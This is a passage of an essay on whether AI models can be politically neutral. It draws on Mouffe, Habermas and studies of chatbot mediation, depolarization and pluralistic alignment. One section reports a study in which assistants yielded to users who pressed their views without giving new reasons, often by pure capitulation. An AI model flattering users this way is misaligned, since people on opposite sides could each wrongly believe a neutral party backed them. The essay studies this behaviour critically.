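Kudina and de Boer (2024), in *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language*, argue that the political effects of chatbots go beyond misinformation and warn of political de-skilling, in which people become less able to engage critically and act together. The driver's case shows how this could happen. If she asks a colleague in the canteen about the vote, she may gain an ally or find out that the night shift won't strike. If she asks an assistant instead, she gets an answer without talking to anyone who might join her. As a remedy, they look to parrhesia, the ancient Greek term for frank speech. For the philosopher Michel Foucault, this involves taking a risk, as the driver would if she confronted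 the depot manager in front of her colleagues.

This is a philosophical argument without measurements, and assistants could also have the opposite effect. A driver who has never spoken at a meeting could use an assistant to practise her speech or find out how a strike ballot works.

Habermas's theory also gives reasons to worry. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a chatbot can't take part in discussion as Habermas understood it. When people speak, they implicitly claim that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and others can hold them to this. A chatbot has no experience or social ties to back up such claims, but it can still change the language people use to understand their needs. If the driver writes that the company is stealing her breaks and the chatbot keeps replying that she "feels undervalued", she may start to describe a pay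 cut as a morale problem.

Assistants can also hide a conflict by agreeing with each user. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, wrote 198 short conversations on subjects such as health, money and civic life. In each, a user asked for guidance and expressed a view that involved values. After the model replied, the user insisted on a stronger version of the view without giving a new reason. Three people outside the research team then judged whether the model changed its position and why.

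Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73% of the 198 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of the 100 it received. When Claude revised its position, the judges found good reasons for the change in 18% of cases and pure capitulation in 49%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 11% and 62%. Both models yielded least on factual questions and most on personal and professional ones.

The users never offered a new reason, so a model could change its answer on principle only by thinking of one itself. The figures for capitulation may be too high, because the judges had to count ambiguous cases as capitulation. Vishwarupe and colleagues call their figures a lower limit, but this rule implies the reverse. About a third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so some of the changes in the models' answers may have been harmless. Still, if the driver and her manager each pressed the same assistant,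 both might believe that a neutral party had backed them.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ask whose idea of a "principled" revision their test uses, and acknowledge that other researchers might accept lived experience or moral intuition as a reason. Mouffe would go further, because she compares accepting an adversary's view to a conversion. A test that approves only changes based on evidence and argument therefore already favours Habermas's picture of politics.

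### The Habermas Machine

In October 2024, researchers led by Michael Henry Tessler at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* that tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people. Small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive political questions. One language model drafted statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together.

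The participants dealt only with the machine and did not argue with one another, whereas Habermas wanted people to answer each other's reasons. The groups also had nothing to win or lose from the statement. Strangers can agree on a paragraph about the right to strike more easily than drivers and owners can divide £704,000. However, the process involved more than finding a midpoint between opinions, since members could object to a draft and the successful statements included minority views.

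*Computing Consensus* criticizes a related tool called Polis, in which participants react to each other's short comments on a topic chosen by the organizers. The paper argues that technologists who promise to save democracy with such tools are also promoting their own idea of what democracy is. Mouffe would probably add that choosing the topic is an exercise of power. If a city asks residents how to improve its privatized buses, it has already decided not to ask whether it should own them.

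Later researchers have kept looking for agreement. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) describes work by Govers and colleagues, who had language models use different strategies for resolving conflicts. The most cooperative strategies were best at reducing polarization and making consensus seem achievable. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) sets a different goal, "meta-consensus", in which people understand why they disagree but may still disagree sharply about what to do. This comes closer to what Mouffe wants, because the drivers and the owners could reach it without either side giving up any money, but she would still ask who decided which considerations were relevant.

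### Chatbots that argue politely

The best evidence in favour of civil chatbots comes from two experiments that Hruschka and Appel ran with 1,035 American adults in early 2025 and reported in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*. Participants gave their positions on gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy and the war in Ukraine. Most then chatted with GPT-4o-mini, which argued against them on the issue where their position was most extreme. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged their views and asked questions. The control group chatted about firefighters.

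When the two experiments were pooled, people who had argued with either chatbot ended up with less extreme positions than the control group, by about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. The chatbot's tone made no clear difference to this, but it did affect how people felt about those who disagreed with them. People who had talked to the chatbot that listened felt warmer towards them, and were more willing to talk to them, than people who had argued with the blunt one. A third version, which was polite but asked no questions, did no better than the control group in this respect. Hruschka and Appel measured everything straight after the chat, so they can't say whether the effects lasted.

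Mouffe would probably count the warmer feelings as a gain, since they could help people treat enemies as adversaries. But her test, as *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) explains, is whether people uphold an opponent's right to take part, however heated the argument gets. A union official may loathe the company's managing director and still respect the director's right to make a case to the drivers before the vote. The experiments did not measure whether participants respected their opponents' right to take part.

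She would have less reason to welcome the milder positions. Hruschka and Appel measured polarization as distance from the middle of the scale, a method that *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) says several other studies also use. Someone who switched from one extreme to the opposite one would show no change. On a similar scale in 1858, an abolitionist would have been as polarized as a slaveholder, and a chatbot that moved both towards the middle would have reduced polarization in both cases. Hruschka and Appel chose issues on which they thought moderation was a reasonable goal, and they warn against depolarizing a minority's struggle for equal rights.

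Their results still count against the idea that civility takes the politics out of a conflict, because the chatbot that listened to its users disagreed with them throughout. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) also finds that tone and position can change separately. After ChatGPT launched, political positions online became more extreme while hostility fell. Agonists might like that combination. But a language model may make an angry person's post more polite without making the person less angry, so a more civil website doesn't necessarily have more tolerant users.

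### A fight over the word "neutral"

The White House's July 2025 order on "ideologically neutral" AI, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", shows people fighting over neutrality itself. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put the order into their contracts. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that the order's broad definition of ideological bias includes concepts such as "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Americans disagree about whether systemic racism explains much about their country, and this definition treats only one side of that disagreement as ideological.

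Supporters of the order can answer that developers had already built their own politics into their models and called it safety. Conservatives saw evidence of this when Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of America's founders. Mouffe's theory explains the quarrel well, since each side wants its own view to be the standard for judging the other's. But critics of the order also rely on the ideal of neutrality when they complain that the order singles out one side's concepts. Without that ideal, they could say only that they would have singled out different concepts.

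When Brookings asked seven chatbots to rate the two main American parties from 0 to 100, nearly all gave both parties 50 or declined. Arya, which Gab designed to be conservative, gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70. Scoring both parties 50 is even-handed, but a voter learns nothing from it about what the parties want. In July 2025, a user asked Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, a new version named low fertility rates. Everyone could see that Musk had changed the default and could argue with him about it. When a company changes its model without saying so, users are more likely to assume the new answer is neutral.

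### Whom does Mouffe leave out?

Mouffe also excludes some opponents. The reviewer of *On the Political* quotes her as writing that a democracy "cannot treat those who put its basic institutions into question as legitimate adversaries", and asks who decides, suspecting that whoever already holds power will. Requiring a commitment to liberty and equality also excludes many people who reject one or the other, such as those who want clergy to rule. Rawls would exclude them too, as unreasonable, but Mouffe is more candid because she admits that excluding them is a political decision.

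She also says little about what makes a conflict good. The reviewer compares her politics to football, where the teams compete hard under rules they didn't write, and complains that the result looks much like existing parliaments. Under her theory, the drivers should respect the owners' right to make their case, but she doesn't say whether they may block the depot gates or how much anger is too much. Mihai, in *Theorizing Agonistic Emotions*, agrees with Mouffe that politics can't do without passions and that people should tame them rather than repress them. But a picket line and a mob outside a hostel for asylum seekers can be equally passionate, so an assistant that tried to encourage passion would need some other way to tell them apart.

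The assistant could meet Mouffe's objection to the imagined answer without encouraging anyone's anger. It could tell the driver, politely and without taking a side, that she and the owners want the same £704,000. A day on strike would cost her about £128 in wages, so after 14 days she would have lost roughly what the breaks are worth to her in a year. The company would lose fares, and its managers may be betting that the drivers can't afford to stay out. The result may depend on how many of the other 399 drivers vote to strike, which she can find out only by asking them.

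## What would an assistant built for disagreement do?

In the plain answer, the assistant told the bus driver what she and the owners were fighting over, then left her to talk to her colleagues. Designers influenced by Mouffe want technology to do more of this, by exposing conflicts and helping people take part in them. Their work began long before ChatGPT, with maps, websites and toy robots.

### Maps, robots and public arguments

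*Adversarial Design* (DiSalvo, 2012) distinguishes design for politics, which helps a system of government work better, from political design, which challenges it. Redesigning a ballot paper so that voters make fewer mistakes is design for politics. The book's main example of political design is Million Dollar Blocks, a set of maps by Laura Kurgan and her colleagues. Crime maps usually show where crimes happen, but these showed where prisoners' homes were. On some city blocks, the government was spending more than a million dollars a year to imprison residents. The maps made it natural to ask what else that money could do there, but they did not recommend a policy.

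DiSalvo calls such work adversarial, after Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies. The term is unrelated to adversarial attacks on AI models, in which someone crafts an input to make a model fail.

He names three tactics. The first, revealing hegemony, means showing who has influence and how they use it. Exxon Secrets, a website that Josh On built for Greenpeace in 2004, let users trace money from ExxonMobil's foundation to people and groups who questioned climate change. The second, reconfiguring the remainder, means working with what designers usually leave out. Designers usually make robots obliging, for example, so Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby made prototypes of needy and neurotic ones. The third, articulating collectives, means connecting people and things so that they can act on an issue together. In 2002, Natalie Jeremijenko and her collaborators released a pack of toy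 robot dogs with pollution sensors on the site of an old glass factory in the Bronx, and turned the release into a media event about toxic waste.

Greenpeace's website openly took a side. DiSalvo thinks agonistic design has to be biased, because Mouffe denies that any position is neutral. Bias is easy to accept from a campaign group, since ExxonMobil can publish its own website, but harder to accept from an assistant that millions of people on every side use. An agonistic assistant would therefore have to present more than one side.

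In *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, Crawford (2016) objects that software that ranks and recommends picks winners out of users' sight. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users voted up a false theory that a missing student was one of the bombers. Many users had disputed the theory, but the votes made it look like a consensus, and news organisations repeated it. Crawford suggests that platforms copy Wikipedia's "talk" and "view history" pages, where anyone can read the arguments behind an article.

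In 2019, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt proposed "agonistic machine learning". Organisations that use a model to make decisions about people would have to explore rival ways of modelling the same person or event. A bank's model might rate a woman as unreliable because she has changed jobs five times, while a rival model might give more weight to her ten years of paying rent on time. The woman could then challenge both the bank's decision and its description of her.

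### Rudeness is not agonism

Crawford and Hildebrandt wanted people to be able to argue with a system. In *Antagonistic AI*, Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) made an early case for disagreeable chatbots that would argue with their users. They thought training had made assistants servile and evasive, and that some users would benefit from the opposite.

The researchers first tried hostile prompts on themselves. One prompt, "Debbie Downer", made the model harshly criticise every idea, and one researcher found it so useful for brainstorming that they kept using it. Llama 2 told another researcher that quitting smoking was a stupid idea. The researchers then held a two-hour workshop with 17 people, recruited from university mailing lists and their own contacts. The participants listed how assistants behave ("very HR", "waits its turn") and the opposites of those behaviours, then split into five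 teams to invent products that would use the opposites to help people. One team proposed an assistant that would help young people rehearse coming out by simulating hostile reactions. Another proposed smart glasses that would criticise the wearer's clothes, speech and posture until the wearer seemed to belong to a higher social class.

Cai and colleagues sorted the possible techniques into eight groups, which range from disagreement and interruption to intimidation, manipulation and humiliation. They set three conditions for using them. Users must consent, which includes knowing what to expect and being able to stop at any moment. The context must be right, because someone who usually enjoys a savage review of a business plan may not be able to bear one after a funeral. The hostility must also be framed, for example by a stated purpose or a role that the chatbot plays. They acknowledge that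 they have no evidence that any of these designs works, a criticism that also appeared in GPT-4's response when they prompted it to attack their draft.

They also write that their approach is "not centrally politically oriented". Mouffe's agonism concerns who may contest a social order, which people can do in any tone, so rudeness alone does not make a system agonistic. The smart glasses insult their wearer but leave the class hierarchy in place and even help to enforce it. Exxon Secrets challenges the influence of one of the world's largest companies while being polite to its users.

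### Two experiments

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, August 2026) reports an experiment that drew on Mouffe's ideas. Forty-five design students drafted a redesign of a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. Fifteen then reviewed their own work, 15 worked through written guidance on who might object and why, and 15 received two rounds of four objections from an AI agent, each from the standpoint of someone the design would affect. All 45 revised their drafts afterward. The table gives each group's average.

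| Measure | Own review | Written guidance | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| "Reconsidered what makes a design effective" (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| "The activity changed my design thinking" (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students with the agent edited more than three times as many ideas as students who reviewed their own work. One student had planned a chatbot that would resolve every question online. After the agent objected that older residents might not use computers or smartphones, the student had the chatbot refer people to the city's call centre. But students with the written guidance did nearly as well, and Han and Martelaro report no significant difference between them and the students with the agent on any of these measures. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from thinking about opponents,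 which written guidance can also prompt.

Han and Martelaro call their findings exploratory and warn that such a small sample probably exaggerates the effects. They tested the agent only with a harsh tone. One student ignored the tone and read for the information, while another came away feeling that the whole design was worthless.

The students could also mark ideas as closed to further objections, and 11 of the 15 did. Some of them protected their decision to use AI or a chatbot. They welcomed challenges to the details but ruled out challenges to the premise, which an agonist would most want. Han and Martelaro add that students might treat a design as tested because software had raised objections to it. The agent can generate an objection that an older resident might have, but it can't show how many residents share it.

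In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) built an image generator that shows users disputed readings of their request before it generates an image. It searches Wikipedia for related pages and ranks them by the number of edits per editor, because repeated edits by a few people suggest a dispute. A language model then turns sections of the most disputed pages into different descriptions of the picture, each with a reason, and the user chooses one. A student who requested pictures of the women's suffrage movement was reluctant to include women who weren't white, because many leaders of the American movement had held racist views. The student reconsidered after reading that Black women had led suffrage organisations of their own.

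Shaw and colleagues had 29 students at one American university make collages with this generator and three others. With a plain generator, 98% of the pictures students added were ones they already intended to make. The figure was 95% for a generator that silently rewrote requests to make the people pictured more diverse, 90% for one that suggested more detailed requests, and 67% for the agonistic one. Students often rejected the silently diversified pictures as inaccurate, so they seem to accept an unexpected picture more readily when they can read the reason for it.

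Some of the effect was built in, because the model had instructions to contradict what an average person would imagine. Some surprises also involved no dispute. When a student asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, the model gave suggestions based on Haiti's declaration. As the student said, this exposed an assumption, but Haitians and Americans don't disagree about who signed which document.

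### A cast of characters

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, a research agenda from October 2026, propose replacing the assistant's single voice with several personas that answer side by side. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. They list eight choices for designers:

- how many voices there are
- how much the voices differ
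- whether they appear together or in turn
- how far users can change them
- whether the cast changes during a conversation
- how the interface labels each voice
- which voice comes first or counts for most
- who chooses the cast

The agenda reviews existing research and includes no user study of its own. In one experiment it cites, by Song and colleagues, several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. A cast of agents that leaned one way could therefore be more persuasive than one biased assistant.

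Ghosh and colleagues draw much of their inspiration from online games such as World of Warcraft, in which a healer and a fighter each see a different part of the battle. But those players all want to beat the same monster, whereas a landlord and a tenant want different rents. Characters chosen for their different temperaments could miss that conflict completely, since an optimistic landlord and an optimistic tenant would still disagree about the rent.

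### Should a city cap rents?

Suppose a city council is about to vote on capping rent increases at 3% a year, and a resident asks an assistant whether the council should approve the cap. An assistant aiming for balance might say that caps help some tenants stay in their homes but may discourage building, and conclude that a modest cap with incentives for developers could work for everyone.

An agonistic answer could start with how much money each side gains or loses. If a landlord would otherwise have raised a $1,200 monthly rent by 8%, the rent cap saves the tenant $720 in the first year and costs the landlord the same amount. Someone who hopes to move to the city next year gets none of that money and may find fewer flats. The economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian reported in 2019 that rent control in San Francisco had helped tenants stay in their homes. They also found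 that landlords subject to it had cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, which pushed up rents across the city.

The assistant would then put each side's case as its supporters would. A tenant might say that keeping a home matters more than the return on an investment. A landlord might ask why the owners of existing flats should pay for a shortage that the whole city created. A newcomer might say that the rent cap protects whoever arrived first. The San Francisco figures can't settle which of these claims should win.

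| Design choice | Balanced answer | Agonistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Advantages and drawbacks of caps | Who gains and who pays |
| Voices | One voice that summarises everyone | A tenant, a landlord and a newcomer, each with their own reasons |
| Evidence | Mixed in with the arguments | Separate from the dispute over who owes what to whom |
| Options | The proposal before the council | Also options the council left out, such as building public housing |
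| Ending | A compromise | An open disagreement, the date of the hearing, and contacts for the tenants' union and the landlords' association |
| Correction | A complaint to the company | A public page where tenants and landlords can dispute the answer |

The agonistic answer uses all three of DiSalvo's tactics: it shows who has power over the result, brings back an option the council dropped, and puts the resident in touch with other people. It is no ruder than the balanced answer. It isn't neutral either, because it treats rent mainly as a conflict of interests. A planner who thinks the problem is a shortage of homes might call that misleading, since new building could help both tenants and newcomers. The assistant could add the planner's view, but it would still have to decide whether to open with the conflict or the shortage.

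### Who picks the fight?

Disagreement can become entertainment. DiSalvo describes *Agonistics*, an online game by Warren Sack in which players move towards the centre of the screen as others take up their ideas. One way to win is to say something provocative. A company that makes money from attention could use provocation the same way, having a landlord and a tenant trade insults all evening while the resident learns nothing about the vote. Cai and colleagues count entertainment among the benefits of antagonistic AI. A developer could check whether users are learning by asking them afterwards to state the case they oppose, and asking that case's supporters whether they recognise it.

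The company also still chooses the adversaries. It would have to decide whether to include someone who wants to abolish private renting, or a landlord who refuses to let to immigrants. Mouffe admits that drawing such lines is a political decision, but she was writing about democratic politics, not product teams. Using Wikipedia, as Shaw and colleagues did, moves part of the choice to Wikipedia's editors, who have their own biases. Letting users choose would invite the problem that Han and Martelaro's students illustrated, and Ghosh and colleagues likewise expect users to pick opponents they find comfortable. It would be better to have the tenants' union and the landlords' association write their own entries, because members could then complain to their own organization about a bad entry.

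In a private chat, the resident could win every argument with an imaginary landlord without a real landlord hearing any of it. Kurgan's maps, by contrast, led to an exhibition and a planning workshop with community groups. Crawford's proposal would help here. If the assistant's standard answer on rent caps had a public talk page, tenants and landlords could argue with each other about what it should include, and the resident could read that argument as well as the answer.

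Many users want help rather than an argument. Vaithilingam, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Imagining a Future of Designing with AI*, cite workplace research which found that conflict can help groups with open-ended problems but not with routine tasks. They suggest that an AI system should push back while a project's aims are still open and push back less once the work becomes routine. They also want disagreements to end in a synthesis. That suits a team that has to finish one video game, but people who lose a vote on rent may reasonably want to reopen the question after the next election.

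If a tenant has until Friday to reply to her landlord's 12% rent increase, the assistant should write the letter. Making her listen to the landlord's side first would waste her time. If she asks whether the city ought to cap rents, the assistant should give her the landlord's best case.

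## Can neutrality be repaired by degrees, by disclosure or by user choice?

Few companies want to sell an assistant that starts arguments about issues such as rent. Most would rather keep neutrality as an ideal and fix its problems. They could aim for approximate neutrality, tell users which moral outlook lies behind the default, or let users replace that outlook with their own.

### Coming close

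*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* argues that every answer to a political question takes some position, even a moderate one, and that saying nothing helps whoever is already ahead. But Raz thought neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and the paper proposes eight ways to approximate it. An assistant can refuse a question, offer related facts without answering, present every reasonable view, or take a side and label the bias. A developer can make the system treat all users alike, make it mirror each user's leanings, or publish its biases. A market can offer many assistants that lean in different directions.

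Each technique has drawbacks. An assistant that avoids a question about school funding by reporting that schools now get 30% of the budget may seem to endorse that figure. Presenting every view makes answers long and can make bad arguments seem more credible.

The list also shows a problem with treating neutrality as a matter of degree. Giving everyone the same answer and mirroring each user both count as steps towards neutrality, but an assistant can't do both, so becoming more neutral in one sense makes it less neutral in the other.

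The researchers drew a flow chart matching techniques to questions and used it to compare four models. Under the chart, a model should generally present several views on political opinions. GPT-4o did so 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. Questions about universal human rights were supposed to get a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of cases. These models are old, and the chart is now more interesting than the scores. Rawls could defend the chart, since rights are principles of right. Mouffe would point out that the researchers had decided which disputes were open before any model answered. They do call their choices subjective, which is the kind of admission she asks for.

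### Approval from both sides

Stray would let the people who disagree judge the answers. His model is Wikipedia, whose editors try to write articles that the parties to a dispute will accept as fair accounts of their views. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* turns this into a rule for choosing between answers. The rule discards any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other side less, then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

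The researchers tested the rule on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. They took nearly all of their 200 questions, some calm and some furious, from Reddit and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. The researchers had GPT-5.4 write the other three, two that each argued for one side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph. Participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives average approval for some of the answers, from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

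| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Conservative case only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people liked it only slightly less than an answer that took their own side. The main exception was abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the liberal case appeared beside their own. The researchers attributed this to disapproval of including the other side at all. Sandel would probably have expected this result, because someone who believes that abortion kills a child won't think it fair to give each side a paragraph.

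Participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers. A language model sorted their comments on these answers. In 45% of the comments, participants complained that the answer was one-sided, and in 45% that it oversimplified, with some comments making both complaints. About 10% objected to false balance, so this complaint came up for roughly one balanced answer in 250. One opponent of school vouchers wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". About 7% objected to cost-benefit reasoning about a moral question.

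That is a good result for a developer who wants Americans to trust the same assistant. It is weak evidence on the communitarian charge, because every issue was a public policy with two sides, and none concerned personal obligations such as what an only son owes his parents. People who think both sides share a mistaken assumption were not represented. The researchers suggest finding the sides from survey data instead. If an answer has room for four positions, their method guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population, but not to smaller groups such as the Amish.

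The researchers also answer MacKinnon's objection that equal treatment of unequal parties preserves the status quo. They reply that people dispute who is weaker, and that favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information. Both replies have some force. The researchers add that weaker groups are often minorities, and that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one. But a small side can be the powerful one, as the owners of the bus company are. The researchers also group people into sides by opinion. Pregnant women are not a side in the abortion dispute, so an answer could win equal approval without anyone checking what pregnant women thought of it.

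### Saying where the advice comes from

Joshua-Paul Rebelo's 2026 essay for AI and Faith, *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom*, recommends that assistants be candid about their outlook. People who consult a rabbi or a secular therapist know roughly which outlook will shape the advice, and they can allow for it. Rebelo argues that an assistant that treats a conflict between career and family as a matter of preference also has an outlook, but presents it as common sense. He founded a Christian assistant, Son of God AI, so he stands to gain if users prefer assistants that declare a tradition.

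His comparison with the rabbi only partly holds. A rabbi has studied one tradition for years and can say what it teaches, whereas a language model learned from the Talmud, advice columns and Reddit, and then from raters and written rules. If a user asks the model about its outlook, its answer comes from the same training and may have the same slant.

Outsiders can learn more by studying an assistant's answers. In *FaithfulBench*, Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 555 dilemmas from seven religious traditions and a secular one, then read a sample of the answers that had scored badly. They found eight recurring assumptions, including that only the user can know what is right for them, that distance is a good remedy for a strained relationship, that guilt is a symptom to relieve, and that people may renegotiate a vow when it stops serving them. They consider these norms defensible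 in secular counselling but say that together the norms form "a particular normative tradition that presents itself as neutral".

This is close to what MacIntyre said about liberalism. The researchers, some of whom work for faith-based organisations, read the failures informally, so their evidence can't show how common each assumption is. But it suggests what a useful disclosure might look like. The engineer in Hamburg would learn more from "This assistant tends to treat family duties as negotiable" than from "this assistant may be biased".

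A single political label would often mislead. In the approval study, Grok's default answers leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* proposes a "political nutrition label" that would list different kinds of bias separately, with versions for different countries and languages. But the same paper cites research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias, so a label may not prevent that influence.

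Disclosure would largely satisfy Haraway, who wanted people to say where their view comes from. It could also answer Mouffe's complaint about hidden power, if the company said who chose the default, why, and which alternatives it rejected. But disclosure wouldn't change the advice given to the woman whose partner controls her wages.

### Three kinds of pluralism

User choice needs a model that can represent more than one outlook. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can do this. Suppose the question is whether grown children must care for their ageing parents.

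- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a Confucian one.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A model of South Korean opinion would say yes 58% of the time.

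The third form suits simulated surveys better than advice, since the engineer would get an answer picked at random. Overton pluralism has the problems of MacIntyre's encyclopaedic standpoint, and somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that pluralism may "never be completely neutral". Researchers usually measure what share of a given set of views an answer covers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that they don't discuss which topics the model leaves out, which an agonist would ask about first. Covering more views also may not make an answer seem more neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral.

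User choice therefore depends mostly on steering.

### How well does steering work?

A model can respond to an instruction without following it faithfully. Suppose 60% of a country's people think that grown children should house their parents. A model says so 30% of the time by default, and 95% of the time once the user names the country. The model has moved in the right direction, but it is now 35 points from local opinion instead of 30. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore recommends comparing the model's answers, both with and without the country named, with evidence of what people in the group think.

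Their survey of the field also shows how averages can hide errors. In a made-up example, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps these figures still matches the overall result of 50%. If the groups were women and men and the question was whether a wife should keep her job, a model could match the national average while attributing women's answers to men and men's to women.

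Naming a culture often isn't enough. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) found that telling models where they would be used brought no reliable benefit, while contrasting local examples helped more. Kadous and colleagues found a similar difference when users pushed back against advice. Two AI judges scored the models' answers from −1 (against the user's tradition) to 1 (what a wise companion from that tradition would endorse). For Catholics and Sunni Muslims, the average score after pushback was −0.03 when the model didn't know the user's faith, 0.40 when one line stated it, and 0.71 when the model had a one-page guide to the tradition. The −0.03 is partly unfair to the models, since OpenAI, for one, tells its models not to guess a user's viewpoint.

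Training can also damage steering. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, started with models that could argue from either end of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. They then trained the models on multiple-choice questions in which the approved answer always came from one end, and the models soon chose that end by default. With more training, the models also became worse at answering from the other end when told to. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed to recognise which answer belonged to which end. Further training on recognition alone brought one model's steering back from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its new default. Recognition and steering therefore seem closely linked, though the researchers don't claim that losing one caused the loss of the other.

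This experiment shows that the default outlook and the alternatives users can choose are connected. A company that trains hard towards one outlook may make the alternatives worse for the users who need them. The experiment doesn't show that commercial assistants have lost any perspective, because they learn from many aims at once. Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method that keeps each perspective's share of the default answers near a target, but the developer still has to set the target.

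Steering can also have side effects. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal workings along one cultural dimension often shifted another. A user who wanted more respect for family duty might also get changes in other values.

### A tradition as a setting

Even perfect steering would help only those who used it. Rebelo says, without giving figures, that most users never specify a framework. Research on other defaults makes this plausible. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that far more workers at an American company saved for retirement once the company enrolled them automatically, though they had been free to join before.

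A communitarian would object even if everyone opened the menu, because picking a tradition from a list makes it look like something a detached individual selects. But a woman who ticks "Catholic" may be reporting what she is, much as she would tell a new doctor that she has diabetes. The objection is stronger when she wants to untick the box.

One of FaithfulBench's users has to help decide whether a dying father should have medical assistance in dying. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had information that the user was a practising Catholic, explained why the Church forbids this and recommended palliative care, and one judge scored the answer 1. The user then asked it to "set the faith aside for a second", and it gave a secular analysis that gave great weight to the father's own choice, which the same judge scored −1. The second answer did what the user asked, as the rule of user sovereignty requires,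 but the benchmark measures advice against the tradition's texts and so counts that answer as a failure. A good priest might have asked why the user wanted to set the faith aside just then, but an assistant has no reason to ask if it treats faith as a setting the user can change.

Someone also has to decide which options users can choose from. Kadous and colleagues first tried a single guide for six families of Protestants. Models with this guide scored 0.79 on Lutheran dilemmas and 0.32 on Methodist ones, so "Protestant" was too broad an option. The researchers then had a language model answer 50 ordinary questions according to the authoritative texts of each of seven Protestant traditions. The advice was the same on 78% of the questions and differed in substance on 16%, including some about money and household rules. The researchers kept only the questions on which the traditions agreed.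 A Methodist who wants help with one of the excluded questions would still need a Methodist guide.

A mosque or a family could choose the setting for its members. This would look less individualist and resemble the separate models that some communities build, but it would also let a husband choose which tradition the assistant draws on when it advises his wife. Even if the accountant in Jaipur chose for herself, the "traditional Hindu" setting might give her the version of the tradition that her in-laws prefer.

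Agonists would instead object that if landlords and tenants each set their assistants to agree with them, neither group has to face an adversary or has much reason to fight over the default that everyone else still gets.

| Repair | Communitarian charge | Feminist charge | Agonistic charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees | Untouched: both approving sides may assume that duties depend on choice | Untouched: unequal parties get equal weight | Reduced: adversaries both get a hearing, but the developer picks the sides |
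| Disclosure | Reduced: the default stops posing as free of any tradition, but stays the same | Reduced: users learn whose view it is, but unequal relationships stay as they were | Met, if the company says who chose the default and why, and outsiders can check |
| User choice | Reduced: believers can get advice in their own terms, but their faith becomes a setting | Untouched: pressure at home can shape the choice, or somebody else can make it | Untouched: opponents separate, and the default goes unchallenged |
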